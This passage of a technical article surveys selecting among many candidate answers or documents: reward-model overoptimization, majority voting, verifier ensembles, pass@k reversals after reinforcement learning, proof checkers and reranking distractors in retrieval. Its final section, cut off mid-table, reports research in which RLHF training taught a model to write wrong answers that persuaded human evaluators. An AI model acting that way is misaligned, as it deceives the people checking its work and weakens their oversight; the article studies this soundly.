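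With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain is 0.83 for 10 candidates and peaks at 1.00 for about 147. It then falls to 0.95 for 1,000 and 0.66 for 60,000. The decline is slow because d grows only with the square root of the logarithm of k, so a developer who doubles the number of candidates a few times may not notice it.

Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data both raised true quality. Reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A larger generator gained less from selection, but its quality peaked at almost the same d.

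The experiment's "true" quality was a score from a model, and human judges may be less consistent. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, fitted a new law that includes the amount of preference data. They used a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge and selectors of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and the law explained 97% to 99% of the variation. In their account, heavy selection can still make quality level off or fall.

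For right-or-wrong answers, the best-known demonstration comes from *Large Language Monkeys* by Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), who had Llama 3 models write 10,000 answers to each of 128 MATH problems. For the 8-billion-parameter model, pass@k rose from 82.9% with 100 answers to 98.44% with 10,000. They tried three ways of selecting an answer: a majority vote, a reward model, and a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. Over the same increase in answers, the method that improved most rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%.

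Brown and colleagues read 105 GSM8K solutions with correct final answers to check whether the rare correct answers were lucky guesses, which no selector could recognize by their reasoning. The reasoning was correct in 96 of the 105, so the solutions contained evidence that a better selector could have used.

Guessing may matter more on MATH. Pythia-160M, a tiny model from 2023, had a pass@1 of 0.27% on that benchmark and a pass@10,000 of 57%. Such a model is unlikely to be able to reason through more than half of the problems, so many of its correct answers were probably luck. When the grader checks only the final number, pass@k for very large k partly measures how easy the answers are to guess.

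Selectors have improved since 2024. The AI comparator that Sunkaraneni and colleagues tested recovered 85% of the gap on the two hardest levels of MATH. But it chose among only eight answers, so the result doesn't show how it would perform with 10,000.

### When the most common answer is wrong

The accuracy of a majority vote levels off regardless of the quality of any reward model, because the vote settles on the model's most frequent answer as the pool grows. A large enough vote is almost always right if the model gives the correct answer to a problem 40% of the time and no wrong answer more than 35%. But if it gives the correct answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 45%, a large vote is almost always wrong, even though pass@k approaches 100%.

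Majority voting often picks a wrong answer on problems that a model solves only some of the time. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Qwen3-4B-Base gave both correct and incorrect answers to 125 of 256 problems, and the majority answer was wrong on 41 of those. After 20 steps of training, the model gave mixed answers to 165 of the same 256 problems, and the majority answer was wrong on 81 of those.

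Korman (2026), in *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, tested an "inverse" model as a selector separately on the two kinds of question. An inverse model learns to write the reasoning when given both a question and an answer. To judge a candidate, it computes how probable the candidate's reasoning is, given the candidate's answer. Training rewarded the model for giving higher probabilities to reasoning that led to correct answers.

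Korman used 32 answers per question from a version of Qwen3-0.6B and kept only questions with both correct and wrong answers. In the puzzle Countdown, the player combines four numbers to reach a target.

| Questions | Number | Random pick | Majority vote | Inverse model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, correct answers in the minority | 1,387 | 19.6% | 38.8% | 92.9% |
| Countdown, correct answers in the majority | 2,096 | 81.6% | 99.1% | 99.5% |
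| GSM8K, correct answers in the minority | 141 | 21.7% | 19.3% | 38.3% |
| GSM8K, correct answers in the majority | 331 | 84.8% | 99.7% | 92.7% |

The vote still chose the right answer on some questions where only a minority of the sampled answers were correct, because the wrong answers can vary so much that the correct one is still the most common. On GSM8K, the vote did slightly worse on these questions than picking a sampled answer at random.

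The Countdown result is impressive but has little practical value, since a few lines of code can check whether an expression reaches the target. GSM8K is a more realistic test. There the inverse model gained about 27 questions on which the vote was usually wrong, but lost about 23 on which the vote was nearly always right. Overall, the inverse model scored 76.5% and the vote 75.4%, a difference within the noise. A developer would like to use the vote for one group and the inverse model for the other, but can't tell which group a question belongs to without the answer key. Hu's AI selectors had the same problem on MATH, where they overturned more correct majorities than wrong ones.

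Voting also fails when a question has several valid answers, because votes are split among the correct ones. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (2026) instead uses a symbolic checker, a program that tests whether each candidate answer follows from the stated rules. On 240 questions about cause and effect, the first answer was right 49.6% of the time, while the answer selected by the checker was right 80.0% of the time.

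### Combining weak verifiers

If single reward models and judges are unreliable, a system can pool many of them. Saad-Falcon and colleagues did this with Weaver, which combines 33 open reward models and AI judges in three steps:

1. Each verifier scores every candidate. Weaver converts the scores to yes-or-no verdicts and drops verifiers that seem too inaccurate.
2. It estimates the accuracy of the remaining verifiers from how often they agree.
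3. It gives the more accurate ones more weight and returns the candidate most likely to be correct.

The second step needs almost no answer key. Let π be the share of candidates that are correct, a the probability that a verifier accepts a correct candidate, and b the probability that it accepts a wrong one. If verifiers 1 and 2 make independent errors, both accept a candidate with probability

π·a₁·a₂ + (1 − π)·b₁·b₂.

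Weaver can measure this probability directly, and it estimates π from answer keys for 1% of the questions. Many pairs of verifiers give enough equations to estimate every a and b. Suppose half the candidates are correct. Two verifiers that each accept 90% of correct candidates and 10% of wrong ones will both accept 41% of all candidates, while two that each accept at random half the time will both accept 25%.

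Agreement is misleading when verifiers share errors. Two copies of the same bad verifier always agree, so they would look excellent if judged by agreement. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that each additional verifier helped less, partly because the verifiers had similar biases on hard questions.

They tested Weaver on 100 answers per question from Llama 3.3 70B.

| Questions | First answer | Majority vote | Weaver | pass@100 | Weaver's recovery |
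|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 78.0% | 83.0% | 93.4% | 98.6% | 75% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.9% | 47.4% | 72.1% | 81.0% | 77% |
| MMLU College (exams) | 82.6% | 84.1% | 94.9% | 96.0% | 92% |
| MMLU Pro (harder exams) | 69.9% | 74.4% | 90.2% | 92.0% | 92% |

Weaver's large gains seem to depend on the weighting. Across the four sets, Weaver scored 87.7%, while a plain average of ten highly ranked reward models scored 69.1%, barely above the 68.4% for the first answer.

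The experiment may make Weaver look better than it is, partly because Saad-Falcon and colleagues also explored grouping questions by the observed ratio of correct to incorrect answers, which a user wouldn't know. Weaver had trouble on AIMO 2024, a set of contest problems, because so few of the candidates were correct. It also takes a lot of computation, since dozens of large models have to read every candidate. A small model trained to imitate Weaver's scores kept 98.2% of Weaver's accuracy with a tiny fraction of the computation, but it was trained on other questions from the same benchmarks.

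A strong verifier may also succeed by solving the question itself. Some of Weaver's verifiers were slightly larger than the generator. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), which studied questions about videos, warns that a win over the majority vote doesn't show whether the verifier selected the answer or solved the question. It compared five verifiers on a fixed pool of candidates, and the weakest gained the most from seeing them. A correct answer is equally useful to the user either way, but if the verifier could have answered the question alone, generating a hundred candidates with another model was mostly unnecessary.

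### Whether a larger pool makes checking harder

*Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025) reports a case in which adding candidates made selection more accurate. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote 200 answers to each question and then judged each answer 50 times. The system returned the answer with the highest average score. If several answers scored within five percentage points of the top, the model compared them in pairs.

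| Questions | One answer | Majority vote of 200 | Self-verification of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (high-school contest) | 1 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| MATH | 426 of 500 | 460 of 500 | 467 of 500 |
| LiveBench Math | 104 of 200 | 118 of 200 | 135 of 200 |
| LiveBench Reasoning | 63 of 140 | 75 of 140 | 97 of 140 |

On one AIME problem, 124 of the 200 answers were 1, so 1 won the vote. The correct answer, 601, appeared only once. The judge gave that solution an average verdict of 98%, compared with 76% for the next-best answer and 36% for the most common one.

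To see whether the judging itself got better, Zhao and colleagues looked only at questions that had at least one correct candidate and that the vote did not answer correctly. A random pick from such pools is less likely to be correct as they grow. It succeeds at least half the time with two candidates, but a pool of 200 may contain only one correct answer. The judge's accuracy nevertheless rose with the size of the pool. Zhao and colleagues explain that a larger pool is more likely to contain a correct solution that is also clearly written and rigorous, and so easier to verify.

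A larger pool also contains more wrong answers that a verifier rates highly, and for the verifier of Cobbe and colleagues these eventually outweighed the benefit of adding answers. The Gemini results come from a single run per benchmark and required 10,000 judgments per question. Zhao and colleagues found that leading models of the time were remarkably poor at verifying answers without such heavy computation.

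Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, reached a more pessimistic result with a verifier that scores solutions while they are still being written. After each step, the verifier scores the partial solutions, and the system continues only the best ones. Using Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, they compared this method with plain sampling, which writes complete solutions independently.

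On GSM8K, search guided by one of the verifiers was over 20 points better than plain sampling when each method produced one finished solution per problem. With 16 solutions, search was worse than sampling, and with 32 it was about 5 points worse. On MATH, search guided by another type of verifier fell behind sampling at 4 solutions and was about 20 points behind at 32. The gap was larger on harder problems and on kinds of problems missing from the training data. In 77% to 89% of the failures, the system had produced promising partial solutions at some step, but the verifier had discarded all of them.

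These figures are pass@k values for the finished solutions, so they don't measure how often a user would get a correct answer from a pool of 32. When the system finishes only one solution, pass@k equals the selected success rate, and in that case the verifier helped a great deal. The two studies therefore conflict less than they seem to. A judge that reads complete solutions can still find a rare correct one, but not if a verifier has already discarded the first half of that solution.

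### How the choice of k can reverse a ranking

Zhao and colleagues argue that developers who plan to search among many answers should compare models by pass@k rather than pass@1. The two scores can rank the same models in opposite orders.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared base models with versions further trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The trained versions scored higher on pass@k at small k, but the base models overtook them at large k. The paper concludes that training mostly made the model more likely to use reasoning it could already produce, and that the trained model could no longer solve some problems the base model occasionally solved.

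Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, measured the crossover for Qwen2.5-7B. Omni-MATH is a set of olympiad-level problems. The figures for the trained model are averages of three training runs.

| Model and test | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 16 | k = 64 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, Omni-MATH | 10.2% | 22.4% | 39.2% | 57.8% | 69.1% |
| Trained, Omni-MATH | 25.1% | 36.8% | 49.6% | 60.8% | 68.3% |
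| Base, MATH500 | 34.5% | 61.0% | 82.0% | 93.0% | 96.2% |
| Trained, MATH500 | 74.1% | 88.4% | 95.1% | 96.8% | 97.2% |

The reversal on Omni-MATH is small, about the size of the variation between training runs, and there is none on MATH500. The reversal is much clearer on problems that the base model solves between about 0.2% and 10% of the time. In a separate set of 3,000 problems, training lowered pass@256 by 39 points on problems in this range.

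Zhou's explanation is that training rarely samples correct solutions to these problems. Each training step samples eight answers per problem. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, all eight are wrong in 92% of cases, which leaves no correct answer to reinforce. Training on easier problems also makes the model's answers less varied, and the rare correct solution disappears. As a remedy, Zhou kept the model close to its original behavior on problems where none of the base model's eight answers was correct. This raised pass@1 on Omni-MATH to 29.0% and pass@256 to 73.0%.

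The better choice of model depends on the selector. With 256 candidates on Omni-MATH, the oracle gap is 58.9 points for the base model and 43.2 for the trained one. A selector that recovers half of each gap would succeed 39.7% of the time with the base model and 46.7% with the trained one. If the selector recovers the same share of both gaps, the base model does better only when that share exceeds 95%.

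Assuming equal recovery probably overestimates the base model, because its advantage is on problems where correct answers are rare. If it solves a problem 1% of the time, its pass@256 is 92%, but a grader with Hou's 10% error rate would choose a correct answer at most about 8% of the time. A majority vote would almost certainly fail. The base model's rare solutions would be useful with a selector that makes no mistakes.

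Other training methods lead to similar reversals. On hard Countdown puzzles, Korman's model solved 23% at the first attempt after more reinforcement learning and 19% after learning from the inverse model's reasoning. With 32 attempts, the figures were 79% and 87%. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) recommends comparing the whole pass@k curve. If only pass@1 rises, training has mainly shifted probability toward solutions the model already had. The range of problems the model can solve has grown if it also solves new ones with the same large number of attempts.

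A developer can also use the oracle gap to improve the model's first answer, so that the deployed model needs no selector. Liu, Qian and Chen (2026), in *Learning from the Gap Between Pass@K and Pass@1*, found training questions that a model first got wrong but answered correctly at least once in eight more attempts, then trained the model on those correct answers. On two sets of logic questions, Llama-3.1-8B's first-answer accuracy rose from 50.3% to 62.6% and from 55.4% to 70.7%. Qwen2.5-7B gained only 0.3 points on each, because its extra attempts rarely produced correct answers to questions it had first got wrong. This approach needs an answer key only for the training questions.

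### Proof checkers

A proof checker such as Lean comes closest to the oracle selector. With a proof checker, the selected success rate equals pass@k. In the formal-proof experiment of Sunkaraneni and colleagues, the AI judge's selected success rate was well below pass@k.

Brown and colleagues also treat software tests as automatic verifiers. They report that allowing 250 attempts instead of one raised a model's success on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, from 15.9% to 56%. But those attempts were checked with the benchmark's hidden tests, so 56% is an upper limit for a user who doesn't have them. With Lean, the user can run the same check as the benchmark.

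Most mathematics questions are written in ordinary language, so a proof checker may fail to confirm a correct answer. *JURY-RL* (2026) describes a training method in which a vote proposes an answer and a formal proof has to confirm it. Verification confirmed only about 30% of correct answers with one attempt and nearly 90% with sixteen.

The more serious problem is that Lean checks the proof but not whether the formal statement means what the user intended. Subtraction is a typical source of error, because in Lean's natural numbers 3 − 5 equals 0. A translation that doesn't account for this may be easy to prove but irrelevant to the original problem. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* measured translation errors in logic puzzles. The model's formulas matched the official ones for 70% of puzzles with four people and 45% of those with five, and the checker's lead over a majority vote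 shrank from 37 points to 16.

If each candidate comes with its own formal translation of the problem, a larger k also creates more chances to prove the wrong statement, so the selector again has false positives. The user can avoid this by using one formal statement for all candidates and having someone who understands the problem read it before the search begins.

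## Retrieval experiments: the right document is in the list but the answer is wrong

Document search has the same problem as choosing among several answers. The right document may be in the search results, but something still has to pick it out. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step called the retriever fetches k documents that seem relevant to a question. A language model, called the reader, then receives the question and the documents and writes an answer.

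Two kinds of retriever are common. BM25 ranks documents by the words they share with the question. A dense retriever turns the question and each document into a list of numbers, then ranks the documents by how well their numbers match the question's. This lets it find a passage that says the same thing in different words.

Hit@k is the share of questions for which at least one of the top k documents is useful, which usually means it contains the answer. Recall@k is the share of a question's useful documents that appear in the top k. If four documents answer a question and the top ten include one of them, the question counts as a hit, but its recall@10 is 25%. The two measures are the same when each question has only one useful document, and researchers often write "recall" when they mean hit@k.

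Hit@k corresponds to pass@k, since both count a success if any item in the list is good. The selector is the reader, sometimes helped by a reranker, a second model that reorders the documents before the reader sees them. *The Power of Noise* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2024) reports both the hit rate and the accuracy of the reader, Llama 2 7B, on questions people had typed into Google. Contriever, a dense retriever, searched 100-word passages from Wikipedia.

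| k | BM25 hit@k | Accuracy with BM25 | Contriever hit@k | Accuracy with Contriever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.7% | 20.1% | 25.0% | 16.2% |
| 2 | 41.1% | 22.1% | 35.7% | 18.7% |
| 4 | 52.4% | 20.3% | 47.8% | 18.7% |
| 10 | 66.6% | 24.5% | 60.9% | 21.1% |

Retrieving ten BM25 passages instead of one raised the hit rate by 37 points and accuracy by 4. The true gap is probably smaller, because a passage counted as a hit if it contained the answer's words, even by coincidence. A later replication also found that the prompt and a 15-token answer limit had understated the reader model's accuracy.

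### Where the parallel with pass@k breaks down

A selector that chooses among finished answers can't succeed if all of them are wrong. A reader can, because it may already know the answer. Its accuracy therefore has two parts:

accuracy = hit@k × (accuracy on hits) + (1 − hit@k) × (accuracy on misses).

A model can answer many questions correctly without the right document. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) found in *Lost in the Middle* that GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 56.1% of questions correctly with no documents and 88.3% when it received only the passage with the answer. If a retriever had a hit rate of 80% and irrelevant documents did no harm, these figures would give an accuracy of about 82%, slightly above the hit rate. Hit@k, unlike pass@k, is therefore not a strict upper limit on accuracy, and a recovery figure based on it could exceed 100%.

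A reader can also combine documents. If a question asks which of two companies is older, the reader may need one document about each. Hit@k counts the question as a success even when the list contains only one of the two documents, so recall@k is the better measure for such questions.

The retriever also puts the most promising documents first, so the twentieth is less likely to be useful than the second. The formula 1 − (1 − p)^k doesn't apply because the documents aren't independent draws from one distribution. Because the reader receives all the documents in one prompt, an irrelevant document can change how it uses the right one.

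### Longer lists

Liu and colleagues found that, as the list grew, the accuracy of two older models, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 1.3, leveled off long before the retriever stopped finding more answers. Going from 20 documents to 50 improved accuracy by only about 1.5% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 1% for Claude 1.3.

The position of the right document was part of the explanation. In a separate experiment, exactly one document in each list contained the answer, and the researchers varied its position. The models did best when it came first or last and worst when it was in the middle. With 20 or 30 documents and the answer in the worst position, GPT-3.5-Turbo did worse than with no documents.

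A year later, *Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG* (2024) found that accuracy could also fall. Jin, Yoon and colleagues tested four models, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, with BM25 and with e5, a stronger dense retriever. At k = 40, the hit rate was 73% for BM25 and 90% for e5. As the list grew, accuracy with e5 rose at first, then leveled off or dropped sharply. With BM25, it mostly kept rising or declined only slightly.

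Jin and colleagues found that reordering the documents helped when the list was long but made almost no difference when it was short. They placed the highest-scoring documents at the beginning and end, so five documents ranked 1 to 5 appeared in the order 1, 3, 5, 4, 2.

Later models handle long inputs much better. *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit* (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash was no less accurate on simple factual questions when the answer was in the middle of the input. In *SagaScale* (2026), a benchmark of questions about whole novels, GPT-4.1 scored 50.7% with passages from a simple retriever and 72.1% with the entire book. Most models still did worse on longer books, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy stayed stable across all lengths. *LooGLE v2* (2025), a benchmark of long real-world documents, also found that retrieval usually lowered scores and that fetching fewer passages lowered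 them further.

These results contradict the earlier ones less than they seem to, because a retriever chooses passages that resemble the question, whereas a novel contains everything the reader needs and its other pages weren't chosen for that resemblance. *Generation-Augmented Generation* (2026) still found that accuracy rose and then fell as passages were added in two specialist scientific fields, peaking at three passages in one and five in the other.

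A wrong answer may also have nothing to do with selection. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) distinguishes between missing evidence and evidence that the model had but didn't use, and it mostly blames the retriever. A developer can check whether selection is the problem by giving the reader model only the right passage. If accuracy hardly improves on questions for which the retriever had already found that passage, a better selector won't help.

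### Rerankers that score more documents

A dense retriever takes little computation per question because it processes each document once, before any question is asked. The usual reranker, a cross-encoder, reads the question and one document together and scores the pair. This takes far more computation, so developers normally apply it only to the retriever's top results. It seemed reasonable to expect that scoring more documents would give better results.

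Jacob, Lindgren and colleagues (2024), in *Drowning in Documents*, tested that assumption with three retrievers, four rerankers and eight document collections, five academic and three from business use, each with up to about 10,000 documents. For each combination, the reranker scored the retriever's top K documents, for values of K up to 5,000 or more. They measured recall@10, the share of the relevant documents that the reranker placed in its top ten. With an oracle reranker, recall would never fall as K increased.

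| Result | Academic (60 combinations) | Business (27 combinations) |
|---|---|---|
| Reranking helped at some K | 85.0% | 88.9% |
| It helped at some K and never hurt | 23.3% | 22.2% |
| It helped, and the largest K was best | 3.3% | 14.8% |
| It helped at some K but hurt at the largest | 53.3% | 44.4% |

Reranking was usually worthwhile for fewer than about 100 documents. Jacob and colleagues found that recall dropped sharply beyond that, often below the retriever's own recall, while the gap to the oracle reranker kept growing. The number of documents could also change which reranker did better. One company's full reranker sometimes beat its cheaper version with 50 documents and lost to it with 500.

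Some of the documents that rose to the top had nothing to do with the query. For one query, a claim about lactate levels in Gabonese children, the retriever ranked a relevant malaria study sixth and a document about a combined sink and dishwasher 4,616th. The reranker moved the study down to 34th and the dishwasher document up to fourth. For a query about how a molecule binds to a protein, another reranker placed a trial of exercise for frail older people third. Jacob and colleagues call these errors "phantom hits". They checked by hand whether the rerankers had found relevant documents that nobody had labeled, and concluded that the rerankers had not.

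Phantom hits show that a distractor can look implausible to a person and still be chosen if the selector scores it highly. Jacob and colleagues compare this effect to the way reward models perform worse as the pool of answers grows.

Jacob and colleagues suspect that training is the cause. Training a cross-encoder takes a lot of compute, so developers use few irrelevant documents, mostly from the top of a retriever's list. For one pair of models, the developers trained the retriever with 16,384 random irrelevant documents at a time and the reranker with only four. A reranker may therefore be good at rejecting near misses but bad at rejecting documents on unrelated topics. Jacob and colleagues did not test this explanation by training rerankers differently.

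Another type of reranker kept improving as K rose from 50 to 1,000, and its recall@10 was well above that of the cross-encoders. It used GPT-4o-mini to read 20 documents at a time and put them in order, starting at the bottom of the list and moving up ten places at a time. This method compares documents with one another instead of scoring each separately, but it also uses a more capable model, so the experiment doesn't show which difference mattered. Jacob and colleagues consider it too slow for practical use.

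More recent studies mostly support a moderate K. *Training Documents Reranker with Search Rubrics for Deep Research Agent* (2026) tested 10 to 50 documents, and the gains leveled off or reversed after about 30 on one benchmark and 40 on another. In *Probabilistic Relevance Decisions for Semantic Retrieval* (2026), going from 50 documents to 100 roughly doubled the cost, added only eight documents known to be relevant, and made no clear difference to the final ranking. The benefit of reranking also depends on the retriever. In *When Do Anchor-Based Pointwise LLM Rerankers Help?* (2026), replacing BM25 with a stronger retriever while keeping the same reranker sharply reduced that benefit, because fewer mistakes were left to correct.

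### Search agents

A search agent writes its own queries, reads the results and decides what to search for next, so a later search can find a document that an earlier one missed. In the SagaScale experiment, letting GPT-4.1 search repeatedly raised its score from 50.7% to 58.1%, still well below the 72.1% it scored when given the whole book.

Reranking seems to work well in these systems. In *Rerank Before You Reason*, Sharifymoghaddam and Lin (2026) retrieved 10, 20 or 50 documents for each query, had a language model reorder them, and passed the top five to the agent. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult research questions, reranking consistently improved both the search results and the final answers. Moderate reranking often helped more than letting the agent reason for longer. The reranker compared documents within a list, as GPT-4o-mini did in the earlier experiment, and K never exceeded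 50, so this result is compatible with the failures at K = 5,000.

Selection also varies in difficulty during a search. *Beyond Relevance-Centric Retrieval* (2026) found that rerankers scored lower in later rounds, after the agent had found the easy information and was looking for specific missing facts. The retriever returned fewer good documents in those rounds, so the low scores may not mean that the rerankers chose badly.

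### Measuring how distracting a document is

Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measured how likely one irrelevant passage is to mislead a reader. They gave a model a question and that passage alone, and told it to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage didn't contain the answer. The distracting effect of passage p for question q is

DE(q, p) = 1 − (probability that the model replies "NO-RESPONSE").

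The score is similar to a false positive rate for a single document. Given a passage with a score of 0.9, the model has a 90% chance of attempting an answer when it should decline. Because the model may ignore the instruction and answer from memory, Amiraz and colleagues use the score mainly to compare passages for the same question.

Seven models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, were then given one irrelevant passage along with the passage containing the correct answer. With the correct passage alone, they had answered between 78.5% and 84.1% of questions correctly. Adding a passage with a distracting effect below 0.2 lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 5.4 points. Adding one with a distracting effect above 0.8 lowered it by 5.9 to 11.5 points, with the largest model losing the least.

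In one example, the question was which movie has the song "On the Road Again", and the right passage named *Honeysuckle Rose*. The distractor mentioned the belief that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II* and said it was wrong, but a small model, Falcon-3-3B, still gave that movie as its answer. The passage's distracting effect was 1.00 for this model and 0.04 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama. Across many passages, however, the same ones tended to distract different models, which suggests that a second model would often fail on the same lists.

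### Why a better retriever can supply worse distractors

A weak retriever returns many irrelevant documents, which the reader model can easily dismiss. A strong retriever filters these out, so the wrong documents that remain closely resemble an answer. They are more likely to mislead the reader model because it relies on some of the same clues as the retriever, such as matching names and topics.

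Jin and colleagues tested this by combining one correct passage with irrelevant passages from different sources. The models had the most trouble when the irrelevant passages came from e5, the strongest retriever, and less when they came from BM25 or were chosen at random. Gemini 1.5 Pro did well with random passages but not with the nearly relevant ones that the retrievers returned. Many tests of long-context models use random filler, so they can make a model look more reliable than it will be with real search results.

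Amiraz and colleagues found the same pattern within a single list. Irrelevant passages near the top were more distracting than those further down, and adding a reranker made those in the top five even more distracting. Developers still shouldn't choose a weak retriever for this reason, because a strong one finds the right document more often, and a short list may contain few distractors.

Training the reader can also help. Amiraz and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on questions paired with the most distracting passages they could find. Its accuracy on trivia questions rose from 39.8% to 68.9% when the list contained no relevant passage, compared with 58.4% after training on ordinary reranked results. When the list did contain a relevant passage, the two kinds of training gave almost the same accuracy, 87.0% and 87.5%. The benefit came mainly from the model ignoring irrelevant passages and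 answering from memory.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a weaker retriever that returns k documents has a hit rate of 1 − 0.5/√k, which is 50% for one document and 75% for four. When the right document is in the list, the reader answers correctly 90% of the time, minus one percentage point for each of the other k − 1 documents. The reader never answers from memory.

A stronger retriever has a hit rate of 1 − 0.3/√k, but its distractors are more convincing, and each costs three points.

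| k | Weaker: hit@k | Weaker: correct answers | Stronger: hit@k | Stronger: correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 45.0% | 70.0% | 63.0% |
| 3 | 71.1% | 62.6% | 82.7% | 69.5% |
| 6 | 79.6% | 67.6% | 87.8% | 65.8% |
| 9 | 83.3% | 68.3% | 90.0% | 59.4% |
| 16 | 87.5% | 65.6% | 92.5% | 41.6% |

The best k is 9 for the weaker retriever and 3 for the stronger one. For the weaker retriever, a tenth document would raise the hit rate by 0.9 points, which would raise overall accuracy by 0.7 points. But it would also make the reader one point less accurate on the 83.3% of questions that were already hits, which would lower overall accuracy by 0.8 points.

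The stronger retriever gives slightly better results if the developer adjusts k, the number of documents. If k stays at nine, switching to the stronger retriever lowers accuracy by almost 9 points even though the hit rate rises from 83.3% to 90%, so judging the retrievers by hit@9 alone would lead to the wrong choice.

In real systems, each additional distractor is unlikely to lower accuracy by the same amount. If the first few cause most of the loss, accuracy levels off as more are added.

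### Separating plausibility from list length

When a model generates more answers to a problem, the list gets longer and its most convincing wrong answer usually gets more convincing. This makes the two effects hard to separate in repeated sampling experiments. In retrieval experiments, researchers can build the list themselves, so they can change its length while holding the most convincing wrong answer constant, or the reverse.

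Cuconasu and colleagues tested models on 10,000 questions. They gave each model a passage with the correct answer and added either near misses, which ranked highly but didn't contain the answer, or random passages from Wikipedia. These are the results for Llama 2 when the correct passage came last, next to the question.

| Added passages | Accuracy with near misses | Accuracy with random passages |
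|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.4% | 56.4% |
| 1 | 42.8% | 48.6% |
| 4 | 38.0% | 52.2% |
| 10 | 37.2% | 55.8% |
| 18 | 37.8% | 55.9% |

With 18 added passages, the two lists are about equally long, so the 18-point difference must come mostly from their content. The first near miss lowered the score by 13.6 points, and the next 17 together lowered it by another 5.

Adding random passages sometimes raised accuracy above what the model achieved with the correct passage alone. Eight random passages raised the accuracy of another model, MPT, from 21.5% to 29.1%. Cuconasu and colleagues suggested that random passages might prevent the model from focusing too narrowly on a few words.

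Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026), in *The Powerless Noise*, found a simpler explanation, which is that the original settings caused many failures that had little to do with reading. They reproduced both results with those settings, then tried newer models, a better prompt and a limit of 100 tokens instead of 15. With the original settings, Llama 3 scored 14.6% when given the correct passage alone, because 73.6% of its outputs contained placeholder text such as blanks to fill in. Adding 12 random passages happened to prevent many of these failures, and its score rose to 68.7%.

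With the best new prompt, Llama 3 scored 87.0% with the correct passage alone and 85.1% with 14 random passages added. Across the five models tested, the random passages lowered scores by 0.2 to 2.6 points. They still helped one model slightly with another prompt, but gave no general advantage. Mazuryk and colleagues did not repeat the near-miss experiment with the new settings, so the 2024 figures may also overstate the harm from near-miss passages. Later results from Amiraz and colleagues, with newer models, suggest that much of that harm is real.

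*The First Drop of Ink* (2026) separates the two effects more strictly by keeping the input length fixed and replacing easy or random passages with near misses. Across several models and datasets, much of the loss in accuracy came from the first 10% of near misses. Filtering out half of the distractors may therefore help very little, because the remaining half can still cause most of the loss.

*Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) found a similar leveling off when it varied the number of near misses in a synthetic lookup task. Accuracy fell as the number rose from 100 to 300, then stayed about the same up to 1,000. The paper's theory predicts a steady exponential decline, which fits these results only loosely.

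A developer can run the same kind of test on a RAG system. Adding random passages to lists that contain the right document shows how much the extra length lowers accuracy. Replacing those passages with the retriever's own near misses then shows how much their plausibility lowers it further. If length is the problem, a smaller k or a reader that handles long inputs better should help. If near misses are the problem, training the reader to reject them may help more than shortening the list, because the worst of them tend to rank near the top and may still be included.

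## People and AI judges choosing without an answer key

Tests can check a patch and a proof checker can check a formal proof, but no comparable check exists for a research plan, a long report or a large piece of unfamiliar code. A person or another model has to read the candidates and choose one. If an AI system writes eight research plans, it may take months to learn whether the one chosen was a good one to follow.

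People and AI judges who choose without an answer key are hard to study because the experimenter still needs to know which candidate was right. Some researchers pick a task that has an answer key and hide the key from the judges. Others use expert opinion as the key, which allows more realistic tasks but makes the results harder to interpret.

### Answers from a model trained for approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge a model's outputs without an answer key, both before and after the model was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). This common training method rewards a model for outputs people approve of. Human ratings are expensive, so developers usually use a reward model's scores instead. A language model trained this way may learn to give wrong answers that look right.

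The reading task came from QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens. Each question had two options, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. The model, a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, chose an option and argued for it. The 35 evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or college students, then had three minutes to decide which option was right. They had the passage, but reading all of it would take about 15 minutes at an ordinary pace, so they had to skim it or rely on the model's argument.

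For the programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged solutions to APPS problems. They had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the benchmark's tests (34 on average). Each task used 250 questions, and no evaluator saw the same question twice.

Wen and colleagues trained the reading model in two ways, using either a reward model built for the task or one trained on general chat preferences. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model for code, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. They chose this rule because evaluators in a pilot study wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program. The reward's correlation with the evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 between evaluators and higher than the 0.49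 for actual correctness.

| Task and reward | Wrong verdicts before RLHF | Wrong verdicts after | False positive rate before | False positive rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
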